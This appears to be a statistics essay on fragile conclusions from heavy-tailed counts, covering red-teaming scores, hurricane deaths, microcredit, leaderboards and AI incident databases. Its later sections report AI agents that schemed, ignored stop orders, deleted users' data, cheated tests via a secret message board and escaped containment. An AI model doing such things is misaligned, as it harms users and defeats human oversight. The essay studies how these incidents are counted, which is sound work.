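In another simulation by Huang and colleagues, ten outliers among 1,010 points changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. The approximation selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and removing the selected points didn't restore the negative slope. A simple alternative is to remove the point with the largest exact effect, refit, and repeat. This worked in every realistic test they ran, though it can fail on data built to defeat it.

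### Why resampling can mislead

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data with replacement and refitting the model to each one. When an analyst resamples the ten scores for the new model, the chance of leaving out the 64 is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The other resamples contain it one or more times:

| Copies of the 64 in the resample | Chance | Typical rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
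| None | 35% | 0.44 |
| One | 39% | 2.0 |
| Two | 19% | 3.6 |
| Three or more | 7% | 5.1 or higher |

The bootstrap estimates fall into separate groups with almost nothing between them. The 95% percentile interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 5.5, which correctly reflects great uncertainty but doesn't show the gaps. Most values near 1, for example, almost never occur in a resample. A histogram of the estimates shows the gaps clearly, so the analyst should look at one before reporting the interval.

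The bootstrap can only resample scores that are in the original data. If the sample happens to miss the extreme person, the bootstrap gives a misleadingly narrow interval, and so does a robust standard error. When people share attacks, the analyst also has to resample whole clusters.

### What a permutation test tests

A permutation test shuffles the labels "old model" and "new model" among the twenty scores and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. It doesn't require the scores to follow a Poisson distribution, but it assumes that every assignment of labels to scores would be equally likely if the two models were equally easy to attack.

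The test's result depends on how the analyst measures the difference between the groups. With the difference in means, more than 99.99% of shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, because whichever group receives the 64 gets the higher mean, and in the real data the other nine scores in that group are almost as low as they could be. With ranks, the 64 counts only as the highest score. The p-value is then about 0.01, which suggests that the new model is harder to attack.

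These results are compatible. The data contain no evidence that the average number of successes differs, but fairly strong evidence that a typical red teamer had less success against the new model. Neither p-value gives the size of the difference or rules out a rare person who can break the new model repeatedly.

To test a trend, the analyst shuffles the order of the counts. The five counts have 120 possible orders, and 24 of them produce a rise at least as steep as the real one. These are all the orders with the 40 at the end. The one-sided p-value is therefore 0.20, although the Poisson fit gave *z* = 4.7. Shuffling is not valid for a monthly series in which busy months tend to follow busy months, because it destroys that pattern and can make an ordinary run of busy months look like a significant trend.

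### A published example with monthly counts

Kalu, Tran and colleagues (*Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, 2026) checked their Poisson trends in several of these ways, and their conclusions did not change. They studied tools that let developers sign software with an existing online identity instead of a long-lived secret key. They identified 2,965 reports about usability among about 3,900 public issue reports and fitted a trend over 49 months to each of eight code repositories. Usability reports fell significantly in five repositories, rose in one called OpenPubKey and showed no clear trend in the other two.

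The dispersion statistic exceeded 1.5 in five of the eight series and reached 7.2 for OpenPubKey. Kalu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with robust standard errors and with negative binomial models. All eight trends kept their direction, and the same six remained significant.

The five declines seem well supported by this evidence, at least as descriptions of the number of reports. The evidence for a rise in OpenPubKey is much weaker. Its p-value went from 3 in 10 million under the Poisson model to 0.007 with robust errors and 0.011 with the negative binomial. Kalu and colleagues did not report a quasi-Poisson fit, but multiplying the Poisson standard error by the square root of 7.2 gives *z* = 1.9, just short of significance.

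The size of the rise is even less certain. The Poisson slope implies 4% more reports each month, or a sevenfold increase over the whole period. The negative binomial slope implies 11% more each month, or a nearly 150-fold increase. As with the simulated example in *Linear Model and Extensions*, this gap suggests that a steady exponential trend does not fit the data well.

OpenPubKey had only 96 reports, and its residuals were correlated from one month to the next, a problem that neither alternative model corrects. A burst of reports late in the period could produce all of these results. Refitting the trend without the busiest months would have tested this directly, but Kalu and colleagues did not include that check.

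They also pooled the repositories and found declines in all eleven types of usability problem. Two repositories, Vault and Cosign, supplied 71% of the usability reports, so the pooled trends mostly reflect those two. Deleting one repository at a time would show how much each pooled decline depends on them. The overall decline would probably remain, since three other repositories also showed declines individually.

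### What to do after a failed check

A conclusion depends on one or two units if removing them reverses it, though those units may still be correct and important. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding such a result and suggest treating it as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population. They also show that this sensitivity can arise even when the model is correct and no data points are unusual, if the effect is small relative to the noise.

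Delabie and Goplerud recommend looking for what the influential cases have in common. In a simulated example, they fitted a straight line to 1,000 points that followed a curve. Removing the ten most influential points changed the line considerably, and those points all had extreme predictor values, a sign that the line was the wrong shape. When they fitted a curve, removing its ten most influential points made almost no difference. If no better model resolves the problem, they recommend reporting the results with and without the influential cases, along with the attempts to explain those cases.

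The analyst should start by reading the transcripts from the person with 64 successes. They may show a logging error, extra testing time that calls for an offset, or one attack that worked 64 times. If it was one attack, other people should try it too.

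## What happened when published results were rechecked?

Several published findings have changed when other researchers removed a few observations or modelled the data differently. The closest parallel to heavy-tailed counts in AI evaluations is a 2014 study of hurricane deaths.

### Hurricane names and deaths

In *Female hurricanes are deadlier than male hurricanes*, published in PNAS, Jung, Shavitt and colleagues argued that storms with feminine names kill more people because people take fewer precautions against them. They used data on 94 Atlantic hurricanes that had struck the United States since 1950, and nine raters scored each name for femininity from 1 to 11. They fitted a negative binomial regression of deaths on femininity, minimum air pressure (which is lower in stronger storms) and property damage (adjusted to make different years comparable). Interaction terms let the effect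 of a name depend on the storm's pressure and damage.

The claim was that the link between a name's femininity and deaths depended on how much damage the storm did. Bakkensen and Larson refitted the model in *Population matters when modeling hurricane fatalities* (2014). By their coefficients, for a storm of average pressure and damage, a name one standard deviation more feminine goes with 1.19 times as many deaths, a difference that could be due to chance. If damage is one standard deviation above average, it goes with 2.4 times as many.

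These results come from 92 storms. Jung and colleagues left out Katrina, with 1,833 deaths, and Audrey, with 416, and wrote that keeping them led to a poor fit because of overdispersion. According to *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), they made this decision after running the regressions with both storms included. Both storms had female names, so excluding them works against the claim in a simple comparison of deaths. But the counts were genuine, and Simonsohn and colleagues argue that changing the model would have been better than dropping them. They point out that a textbook by Hilbe, one of the study's authors, suggests 35 ways to deal with overdispersion.

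### The critics and the replies

PNAS published four critical letters. Two of them, by Maley and by Christensen and Christensen, argued that a few very deadly storms produced the result. Christensen and Christensen refitted the model without storms that had killed 100 people or more. In *Reply to Christensen and Christensen and to Malter* (2014), Jung and colleagues called this invalid, because count models are designed for skewed data and analysts should not be "arbitrarily deleting what one imagines are high counts". Their objection to a cutoff of 100 is reasonable, but it applies equally to their own removal of Katrina and Audrey. A negative binomial model is also still sensitive to high counts, as the hospital-stay example showed.

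Maley questioned counting the inland deaths from three storms with female names. Jung and colleagues subtracted them (113 for Camille, 101 for Diane and 50 for Agnes) and reported in *Reply to Maley* (2014) that the interaction remained significant (p = 0.016). The result therefore does not depend on those deaths. This check is weaker than deleting the storms, which stayed in the data with lower counts.

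Christensen and Christensen also noticed that the two interactions point in opposite directions. If feminine names are most dangerous in severe storms, the effect should grow as pressure falls, but in the fitted model it shrinks. For a storm with average damage and pressure one standard deviation below average, a more feminine name is associated with 20% fewer deaths. Jung and colleagues replied that the pressure interaction is unreliable and is driven by some storms with feminine names, high damage and high pressure. Those storms could also be driving the damage interaction, but the reply includes no test with them removed.

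Another dispute concerned the years before 1979, when all the storms had female names. With only the 54 later storms, the damage interaction had a p-value of 0.073. Jung and colleagues then switched to robust standard errors, which they said they had neglected to use in the article, and the p-value fell to 0.004. The standard error must have shrunk by more than a third. This calls for caution because robust standard errors can be too small when a few units have high leverage and therefore small residuals. For all 92 storms, the robust standard error implies a p-value of about 0.004, while Jung and colleagues' bootstrap gave 0.035. They reported no bootstrap for the 54 later storms.

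Malter proposed adding an interaction between pressure and damage, which made the name effect disappear. Jung and colleagues replied that there was no conceptual reason to include this term.

Bakkensen and Larson replaced damage with measures of population, because the same features of a storm determine both damage and deaths. They reported that feminine names then appeared protective, but this overstates their results. In their model with national population, feminine names are still associated with more deaths in a storm of average pressure, whether the population is average or one standard deviation above or below. In their model with coastal population density, feminine names are associated with fewer deaths, but only for storms that hit densely populated areas. The name terms were not jointly significant in any of their three negative binomial models with population.

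Jung and colleagues defended their model in *Reply to Bakkensen and Larson* (2014) by comparing dispersion statistics, which were 1.09 for their model and 1.92 for the critics' model with national population. The 1.09 offers limited support for their model because they calculated it after removing the two storms that had caused the overdispersion. They also scaled each storm's deaths to the 2012 population, so that 20 deaths in 1954 became 39, and the damage interaction remained statistically significant (p = 0.002).

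### The shape of the damage curve

The most convincing criticism is about how the model relates damage to expected deaths. Damage is extremely skewed, but the model used it in plain dollars. With a log link, each additional standard deviation of damage then multiplies expected deaths by the same factor. Because of the interaction between damage and name, it also multiplies the name's effect by a constant factor. At four standard deviations above average damage, the fitted model implies that a name one standard deviation more feminine makes a storm 20 times as deadly. Few storms cause nearly that much damage, but those few have high leverage on the slope.

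In *Hurricanes*, a reanalysis posted with its code, the GitHub user oharar plotted the residuals against damage and found that they curved downwards. When oharar replaced damage in dollars with its square root and a squared term, the curve disappeared, and so did every effect of the storm's name. A reader suggested that a few very costly storms might be creating the curve, but it remained after oharar deleted the three costliest. Deleting Sandy, the storm that stood out most in the residual plot, hardly changed the original model.

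These deletions suggest that no single storm explains the result. However, some effect of the name came back when oharar fitted a flexible curve whose shape could vary with femininity. With names classed only as male or female, the model without a name effect fitted better. Oharar concluded that the data support either a name effect or a non-linear effect of damage, and considered the second more plausible. That seems right, because there is no reason to expect deaths to grow exponentially with dollars of damage.

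### 1,728 versions of one analysis

Each letter proposed a different model, and readers could suspect both sides of choosing whichever model suited them. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore listed the reasonable options for each modeling decision and ran the combinations. They considered six rules for handling extreme storms, from keeping all 94 storms to dropping Katrina, Audrey and the three costliest of the rest. They also varied the measure of femininity, the type of regression, the control variables and how a name's effect could depend on the storm's severity.

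This gave 1,728 analyses. According to *Specification Curve* (2015), an earlier version of their paper, the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were positive, as in the original finding, but only 37 of those were statistically significant. If names had no effect and every test had the correct error rate, about 43 would be significant in that direction on average. Even with the original 92 storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the finding non-significant.

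The 1,728 analyses use the same storms, so the number of significant results could vary widely by chance. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore use a permutation test, which shuffles the names among the storms and reruns all the analyses on each shuffled data set. The test assumes that any storm could have received any name, which was not true before 1979.

A simulation in their supplement shows why they don't trust the individual tests. They generated counts that did not follow a Poisson distribution and ran Poisson regressions on predictors with no effect. More than 40% of the tests were significant at the 5% level, close to the rate that Basu and colleagues found when they added outliers. Bootstrapping the same regressions brought the rate down to 5%.

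### One household in a microcredit trial

Broderick and colleagues applied their search for influential data points to randomised trials of microcredit, small loans to people whom ordinary banks rarely serve. The largest trial, in Mexico, covered more than 16,000 households. Household profits were 4.55 dollars a fortnight lower where the loans were available, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of 0.40 dollars.

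The original interval ran from about −16 to 7, so the trial had not established whether profits rose or fell. More troubling, a few more deletions could produce a significant finding in either direction. Removing one set of 14 households made the loans appear to reduce profits by 10.96 dollars, while removing a different set of 15 made them appear to raise profits by 7.03 dollars.

One household can matter this much because profits are heavy-tailed. Many households earn little or nothing from a business, while a few make very large profits or losses. If the groups with and without access to the loans were about equal in size, the influential household's profit must have differed from its group's average by about 41,000 dollars a fortnight. Removing this household lowered the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, so it accounted for about 70% of the estimated variance.

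A normal distribution with the same overall spread would have a standard deviation of about 380 dollars. Hardly any household would be more than 1,500 dollars from the average, and changing the estimate's sign would require removing about 30 households, which is still only 0.2% of the sample. The heavy tail explains why removing one household was enough, but the estimate would have been fragile anyway because it was small compared with its standard error.

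The trial used ordinary linear regression, so the extreme household also raised the standard error. Readers could see from this that the estimate was imprecise, which plain Poisson standard errors would not have shown.

### Two votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score θ and sets the probability that model *i* beats model *j* at

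1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Huang and colleagues searched 57,477 votes for the ones that most affected which model ranked first. Removing two of them (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. It had lost those two votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. A shortage of data can't fully explain this, because GPT-4-1106-preview had been compared more often than any other model.

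The MT-bench ranking was much more stable. Changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because MT-bench uses expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions. However, MT-bench also compares only six models, while the Chatbot Arena data include 64, and two models are more likely to have almost equal scores when there are more models. Sports data also fit this explanation, since changing the leader required removing 2.2% of matches among ten tennis players but less than 0.02% of games in a much larger set of basketball results.

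In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) repeated the exercise on seven data sets. They also tested the effect of reversing the outcome of a vote or adding new votes. The table shows how many changes each study needed to replace the leader.

| Data set | Comparisons | Removed (Huang) | Removed (Oyarhoseini) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini) |
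|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Both studies used approximate searches, so their numbers are upper limits on how many removals are needed. These limits can be loose. For WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for web-design tasks, one study reported 179 removals and the other 18, although differences in how they prepared the data may explain part of the gap.

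Small changes had less effect on rankings that took uncertainty into account. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also looked for changes that would put a lower-ranked model's whole confidence interval above that of the model just ahead of it. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as reversing the order of their scores. In several data sets, changing no more than 5% of the votes was still enough.

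Each vote is a pairwise comparison with an outcome of 0 or 1. It enters the Bradley–Terry equations as the difference between that outcome and the predicted probability. This residual always lies between −1 and 1, so no vote can be extreme in the way that a count of 64 or a loss of 41,000 dollars can. The two votes against GPT-4-1106-preview were each about as influential as a vote can be, because the model had been strongly expected to win, but they changed the leader only because the top two scores were almost equal. Leaderboards are therefore fragile because margins are close, and a heavier-tailed statistical model would not fix that.

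### Is worst-case deletion a fair test?

In each case, the disputed conclusion depended on an effect or gap that was small compared with the noise in the data, but the appropriate response differs. The hurricane study needed a better curve for damage. The microcredit trial had too little information about the few households with very large profits or losses. A leaderboard can list its top two models as tied.

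An obvious objection to the deletion results is that the researcher picks the data points whose removal does the most damage. Thousands of observations contain vast numbers of small subsets, so finding one that reverses a result may be weak evidence that the result is false. Random data loss is much less harmful. If the Mexican survey had lost 1% of its households at random, the influential one would have had a 1% chance of being among them. Oyarhoseini and colleagues likewise found that up to 30 randomly chosen changes barely affected the overall ranking of models.

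Broderick and colleagues answer that real data are rarely missing at random. Surveyors fail to find some people, others refuse to answer, and some answers get lost or garbled. Someone with an unusually large business may be harder to interview than a neighbour without one. Researchers also want their conclusions to apply beyond the people they studied, and another population may contain more or fewer extreme cases. A standard error measures uncertainty from random sampling, so it doesn't account for either problem.

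Heavy tails strengthen this answer because even a random sample can miss the extreme cases, as in the red-teaming example. If one in every 16,500 households is like the influential one, a new random survey of 16,500 households has a 37% chance of including none of them. Missing them by chance would have the same effect as the worst-case deletion.

On a public leaderboard, someone may also have a reason to choose the most damaging change, so random error is a poor guide to how much the rankings could change. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred rigged votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings on Chatbot Arena.

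The objection is right that overturning a result by deleting cases does not prove it false. Deletion is most informative when it identifies a few cases that someone can examine. A researcher can check whether one household's profit was a data-entry error, or read the two conversations in which a leading model lost to a much weaker one. A list of several hundred influential votes from a very large data set gives much less to investigate, and may only confirm that the effect was small.

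## Can trends in AI incident counts be trusted?

Even with every case included, a trend in AI incidents can reverse depending on what an analyst counts as one incident and which date they give it. Most public databases also depend on news coverage, which varies, and few record how much people used the AI systems involved.

### Reports and incidents

The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced collection that groups news reports by the event they describe. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses 75 incidents from the database that involved autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. They produced 565 reports, an average of 7.5 each. The monthly counts of these incidents are the series used earlier as an example of nearly Poisson data.

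The trend was downward when the researchers counted by report date, but upward when they counted each incident once, in the month it happened. The rate ratio of 0.36 they mention for autonomous vehicles seems to come from the first count. For the second count, their negative binomial model gives a rate ratio of 1.44 (interval 1.11 to 1.87) for each standard deviation of time, about 37 months. That means about 3.5 times as many incidents per month at the end of the period as at the start.

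The variance is close to the mean in the incident series, but at least 12 times the mean in the report series. Differences in how many reports each incident receives are enough to explain the larger ratio. The earlier formula for clusters gives a ratio of 12 if incidents follow a Poisson distribution and the number of reports per incident has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of about 6.

For questions about safety, the incident count is better than the report count, which measures press attention. But recent incidents may not have reached the database yet. For the vehicle incidents, the delay averages 170 days, while the researchers' fitted lognormal distribution has a median of only 17 days, because most reports arrive quickly and a few arrive years late.

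The usual correction, called nowcasting, divides each recent count by the fraction of reports expected to have arrived by now. If that fraction is a fifth, two reported incidents become an estimated ten. The standard error of that estimate is 5 × √2, or about 7, but a Poisson regression would use √10, or about 3. The inflated counts are at the end of the series, where they have the most leverage over the trend. A safer method is to leave the count at two and include the fraction as exposure, using an offset.

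### A p-value that does not fit its data

The same researchers also fitted a straight line to the monthly incident counts. They report a slope of 0.006 incidents per month with a p-value of 0.775, and describe the trend as flat. This cannot be right, because the monthly counts have a variance of only 0.75. For 128 months, the squared distances from the middle of the series add up to 174,752, so the standard error of the slope is about

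√(0.75 / 174,752) = 0.0021

The slope is then 2.9 standard errors from zero, so the p-value should be about 0.004, close to the 0.007 from the negative binomial model. The slope is also consistent with that model, since a rate ratio of 1.44 per 37 months at a mean of 0.62 is equivalent to an increase of 0.006 per month.

A p-value of 0.775 would require a variance of roughly 65 to 90. The report series has a mean of 4.4 per month and a variance 12 to 14 times the mean, or about 53 to 62, so the p-value may come from an earlier analysis of reports. Changing the unit of time multiplies the slope and its standard error by the same factor, so it does not change the p-value. The researchers nevertheless say that the two results are not directly comparable because one model uses standardized time.

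The mistake matters because the paper builds on it. The paper gives each incident a severity weight of 1, 3, 10 or 50 and finds that the weighted total rose by 0.011 per month (p = 0.078). It then suggests that incidents may be getting worse but have stopped becoming more frequent, although by the calculation above, the number of incidents did rise.

The severity trend is also fragile. No incident received the top weight of 50, not even the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 or the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018, because the ratings seem to reflect wider impact on society or regulation instead of physical harm. All 75 incidents together have a weight of only 180. Raising the two fatal crashes to 50 would add about 48 points each, at 41.5 and 19.5 months before the middle of the series. The slope would change by

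−48 × (41.5 + 19.5) / 174,752 = −0.017

The trend would go from 0.011 to about −0.006, so its direction depends on how two incidents are rated. Such ratings are hard to agree on. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

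### Incidents per mile

A rise in incidents may only mean that more vehicles are on the road. Autonomous vehicles are one of the few cases where an analyst can check this, because California requires companies that test them to report their mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the vehicles drove 23.4 million autonomous miles, and the database has 39 incidents from those months, or 1.67 per million miles.

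The number of incidents was roughly level over those four years. The estimated rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month (p = 0.274), which would mean it halved from about 2.2 to 1.1. The interval implied by that p-value runs from a fall of 0.065 a month to a rise of 0.019, so the data are also compatible with vehicles becoming less safe. This result is therefore too uncertain to support the researchers' conclusion that growing deployment, rather than deteriorating safety, accounts for the number of incidents.

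The method also gives every month equal weight. One incident counts as 4 per million miles in a month with 250,000 miles, but as 1 per million in a month with a million miles. A Poisson regression with miles as the exposure would give the busier months more weight, but the incidents and mileage would still cover different driving. The mileage comes only from California, while the incidents also come from elsewhere, and some involve Teslas under human supervision. If a robotaxi company expands to Texas, its incidents there raise the apparent rate because its miles there aren't counted.

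California also requires companies to report every collision, which allows a test of how closely news-based counts track actual collisions. From January 2019 to February 2025, the correlation between monthly incidents in the database and monthly collisions was 0.123. Allowing for a two-month delay raised it only to 0.199, and neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

This is weaker evidence against the database than it looks. A series with about 0.6 incidents a month is mostly Poisson noise, which limits how strongly it can correlate with anything. Even if the expected number of incidents were exactly proportional to the number of collisions, and the collisions had a standard deviation of half their mean, the correlation would be only about 0.37.

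A better test uses a month when the true number is known to have changed. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database's average instead rose slightly over the next six months, by the equivalent of about two incidents in total, which the researchers attribute to heavier coverage. Two incidents could easily be chance, and the database includes other companies, but anyone who relied on it would have missed the suspension's effect.

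### Deepfakes and a substitute for exposure

Nobody records how many deepfakes people make. To analyze 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, the researchers instead used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. They added up the tools' stars, halving each star's weight every 24 months. Their negative binomial model used this index as the exposure and adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake". They then used an algorithm to detect lasting shifts in the variation the model didn't explain, and found a rise in March 2022 that persisted to the end of the series.

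They tested this result by varying their choices one at a time. A rise from a quiet period to an elevated one appeared with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months, with dispersion parameters from 0.5 to 2.0, and across a wide range of algorithm settings. The date of the main shift was less stable, and with a 24-month half-life it fell in September 2021.

Those tests are useful, but they all keep GitHub stars as the measure of use. From February to September 2025, the database has 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the series. Yet in a more detailed version of the analysis, the adjusted risk for those months is back near its long-run average, because the number of stars had also grown. Any conclusion about whether deepfakes became more or less dangerous in 2025 therefore depends on whether stars measure use, and people can star a tool without ever running it.

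The choice of dispersion parameter is also questionable. The data fit best at 0.5, but the researchers used 1.5 because lower values left too little variation for the algorithm to find shifts in. The algorithm still found the shift at 0.5. Forecasts from the same series are much less stable. Three standard methods predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

### A fivefold rise in reports of scheming

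In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X, rather than news reports, for posts in which users shared screenshots of their conversations with AI systems or links to them. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an order to stop.

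Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the researchers collected 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model flagged 183,420 as possibly relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored 5 or more. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents.

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
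| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

The growth is far too large to be random variation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the daily counts in the two periods with a rank-based test and a *t*-test, and both gave p-values below one in a hundred billion. They also estimated growth of 47% a month with a Poisson regression over all 152 days. When they adjusted for the daily number of screened posts and of negative posts about AI, the slope fell from 0.013 to 0.008 per day, lowering the estimated growth to about 27% a month.

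The dispersion statistic was 1.80, so overdispersion was mild compared with the red-teaming data. Multiplying the standard errors by √1.80 gives an interval of about 3.4 to 7.0 around the 4.9-fold rise, still well above 1.7. A negative binomial model of the trend gave a p-value of 0.006. That seems more cautious than necessary, since the quasi-Poisson correction to the adjusted trend gives a p-value of about 0.000004.

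### Duplicates and bunching

Removing duplicates made a large difference to these totals. In February 2026, an agent built with the open-source framework OpenClaw began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, and ignored her commands to stop. Of the 895 posts, 112 are about this one event, and all 112 fall in the last 32 days. Counting each post as a separate incident would have raised the growth from 4.9-fold to about 6.6-fold.

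Shaffer Shane and colleagues first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the texts were at least somewhat alike. Finally, they checked every group of three or more posts and corrected mistakes. For example, they separated six posts about Claude deleting data because each described a different user's loss.

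Another correction split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, which seems too many, because two of the posts describe the deletion of a production database and two others describe the loss of a codebase. The database deletion appears to be one from July 2025, before the study began, so the study dates at least some incidents by when someone posted about them. These errors affect only a few of the 698 incidents, and none of the five posts falls in the last 32 days.

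Each event counts once, so no single event can produce the trend, but a single product could. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models in February 2026. If thousands of people adopt an agent that tends to delete files, their complaints count as separate incidents even though they share a cause. The dispersion statistic might not reveal this, because a product that spreads over several weeks produces a smooth rise in incidents rather than scatter.

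The natural deletion check is to remove one product at a time and refit the trend. The published data do not allow this, because the paper has a chart of daily totals and exact counts for the first and last periods, but no table of incidents by date and product. The totals do allow a rough bound. Reducing the growth to 1.7-fold would require removing about 207 of the last period's 319 incidents (65%) and none from the first. A few odd cases could not account for that many incidents, but one very popular agent might.

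The scoring threshold could also distort the trend. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that qualified. On a test set of 52 posts, the scorer agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers agreed with each other. But if users began to post fuller screenshots, more borderline cases would have reached a 5 even if AI systems behaved no differently. Monthly counts of the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more would help settle this, but the paper gives only their total for the whole period.

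The study is good evidence that far more people posted credible examples of this behaviour. It cannot show that AI systems misbehaved more often per hour of use, because nobody outside the companies knows how much people used them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this and list wider use of agents and changes in reporting among the possible explanations.

### Annual totals

The most widely quoted incident trend is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Its totals, taken from the AI Incident Database, are 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. If both totals were Poisson counts, the 95% interval for the rise would run from 32% to 83%.

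That interval leaves out the main source of uncertainty, which is how the database grows. Our World in Data, which republishes the series in *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), warns that the database keeps adding incidents from past years. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026, after the AI Index came out. At least 37 happened in 2025 and four in 2024. These alone would raise the growth from 55% to 68%. The most recent year is usually the least complete, so a comparison made soon after it ends tends to understate the rise.

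Editors' choices can raise or lower incident counts. At least 15 of the 148 additions concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. An analyst who modelled incidents by country without knowing this would see what looked like a sudden surge in Kosovo.

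Databases also differ in what they include. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the OECD's monitor counted 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025. The OECD monitor groups news stories automatically and includes hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. Each series might show a valid trend under its own rules, but the two can't be joined into a single trend.

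### Registries of agent incidents

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) set out unusually explicit counting rules. They collected 602 candidate events involving AI agents, merged 115 duplicates and kept 487 records. Several reports of one event count as one record, and so does an attack campaign, however many victims it has. A software flaw and a later attack that uses it count as two records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question of whether anyone was harmed.

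These rules prevent double counting, but they don't make the registry a random sample of failures. A generative AI system itself took the action in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm to someone. That share depends heavily on which sources publish. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none involving actual harm, and removing them raises the share to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

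Kumar and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty in two ways. The interval runs from 20% to 29% when they treat every record as independent, and from 15% to 38% when they resample whole websites, as an analyst should when events come in clusters. They state that the registry's counts cannot show how often agents fail or whether failures are becoming more common. Their employer sells security products for agents, so this restraint runs against its commercial interest.

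A company that publishes more about its AI incidents can look worse than its competitors. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's published safety documents, including 13 about a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. METR also identified more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only the 18 incidents it found most interesting.

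### OpenAI's published cases

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* There are good reasons to doubt both the sharp peak and the later improvement that a monthly plot of these cases would suggest.

The cases are probably not independent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's models used a secret message board throughout May and June to exchange ideas about cheating on security tests, and eventually broke out onto the internet. Several cases from those months could therefore share one cause, but a Poisson regression would treat them as independent.

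The peak may also reflect where OpenAI looked. Staff did not notice the message board for weeks. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reports that OpenAI then found further cases while reviewing how one agent had escaped. A search that starts from one escape will tend to find similar ones from around the same time.

OpenAI also decides what to publish. Its agents took over a German-language wiki about coding and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company did not disclose this at first because it considered the episode "similar" to ones it had already shared. Depending on the counting rule, that episode adds more than 15,000 incidents to the count, one, or none. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan,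 2026) describes a search by outsiders that found more affected sites. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) combines several escapes in a single record.

A low count for the months after June could mean that OpenAI's agents behaved better, or that the company has not yet found or published some incidents. To tell which, an outsider would need the date of each incident, the date OpenAI discovered it, the number of hours the agents ran each month and how thoroughly staff reviewed the agents' activity.

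## What should a safety report say about its counts?

Anyone writing a safety report should first decide what quantity to estimate from the counts, which statisticians call the estimand. The scores of the twenty invented red teamers give opposite answers for different estimands:

| Invented data | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average successes per person | 4 | 8 |
| Median successes | 4 | 2 |
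| People with at least one success | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| People with at least four successes | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Highest score | 6 | 64 |

If the concern is total harm, the right summary is the average, including the person with 64 successes. If 1,000 people whose abilities matched the red teamers' attacked each model, they would succeed about 4,000 times against the old model and 8,000 times against the new one. Leaving out the person with 64 would lower the new model's forecast to about 1,800 and wrongly make it appear safer than the old one.

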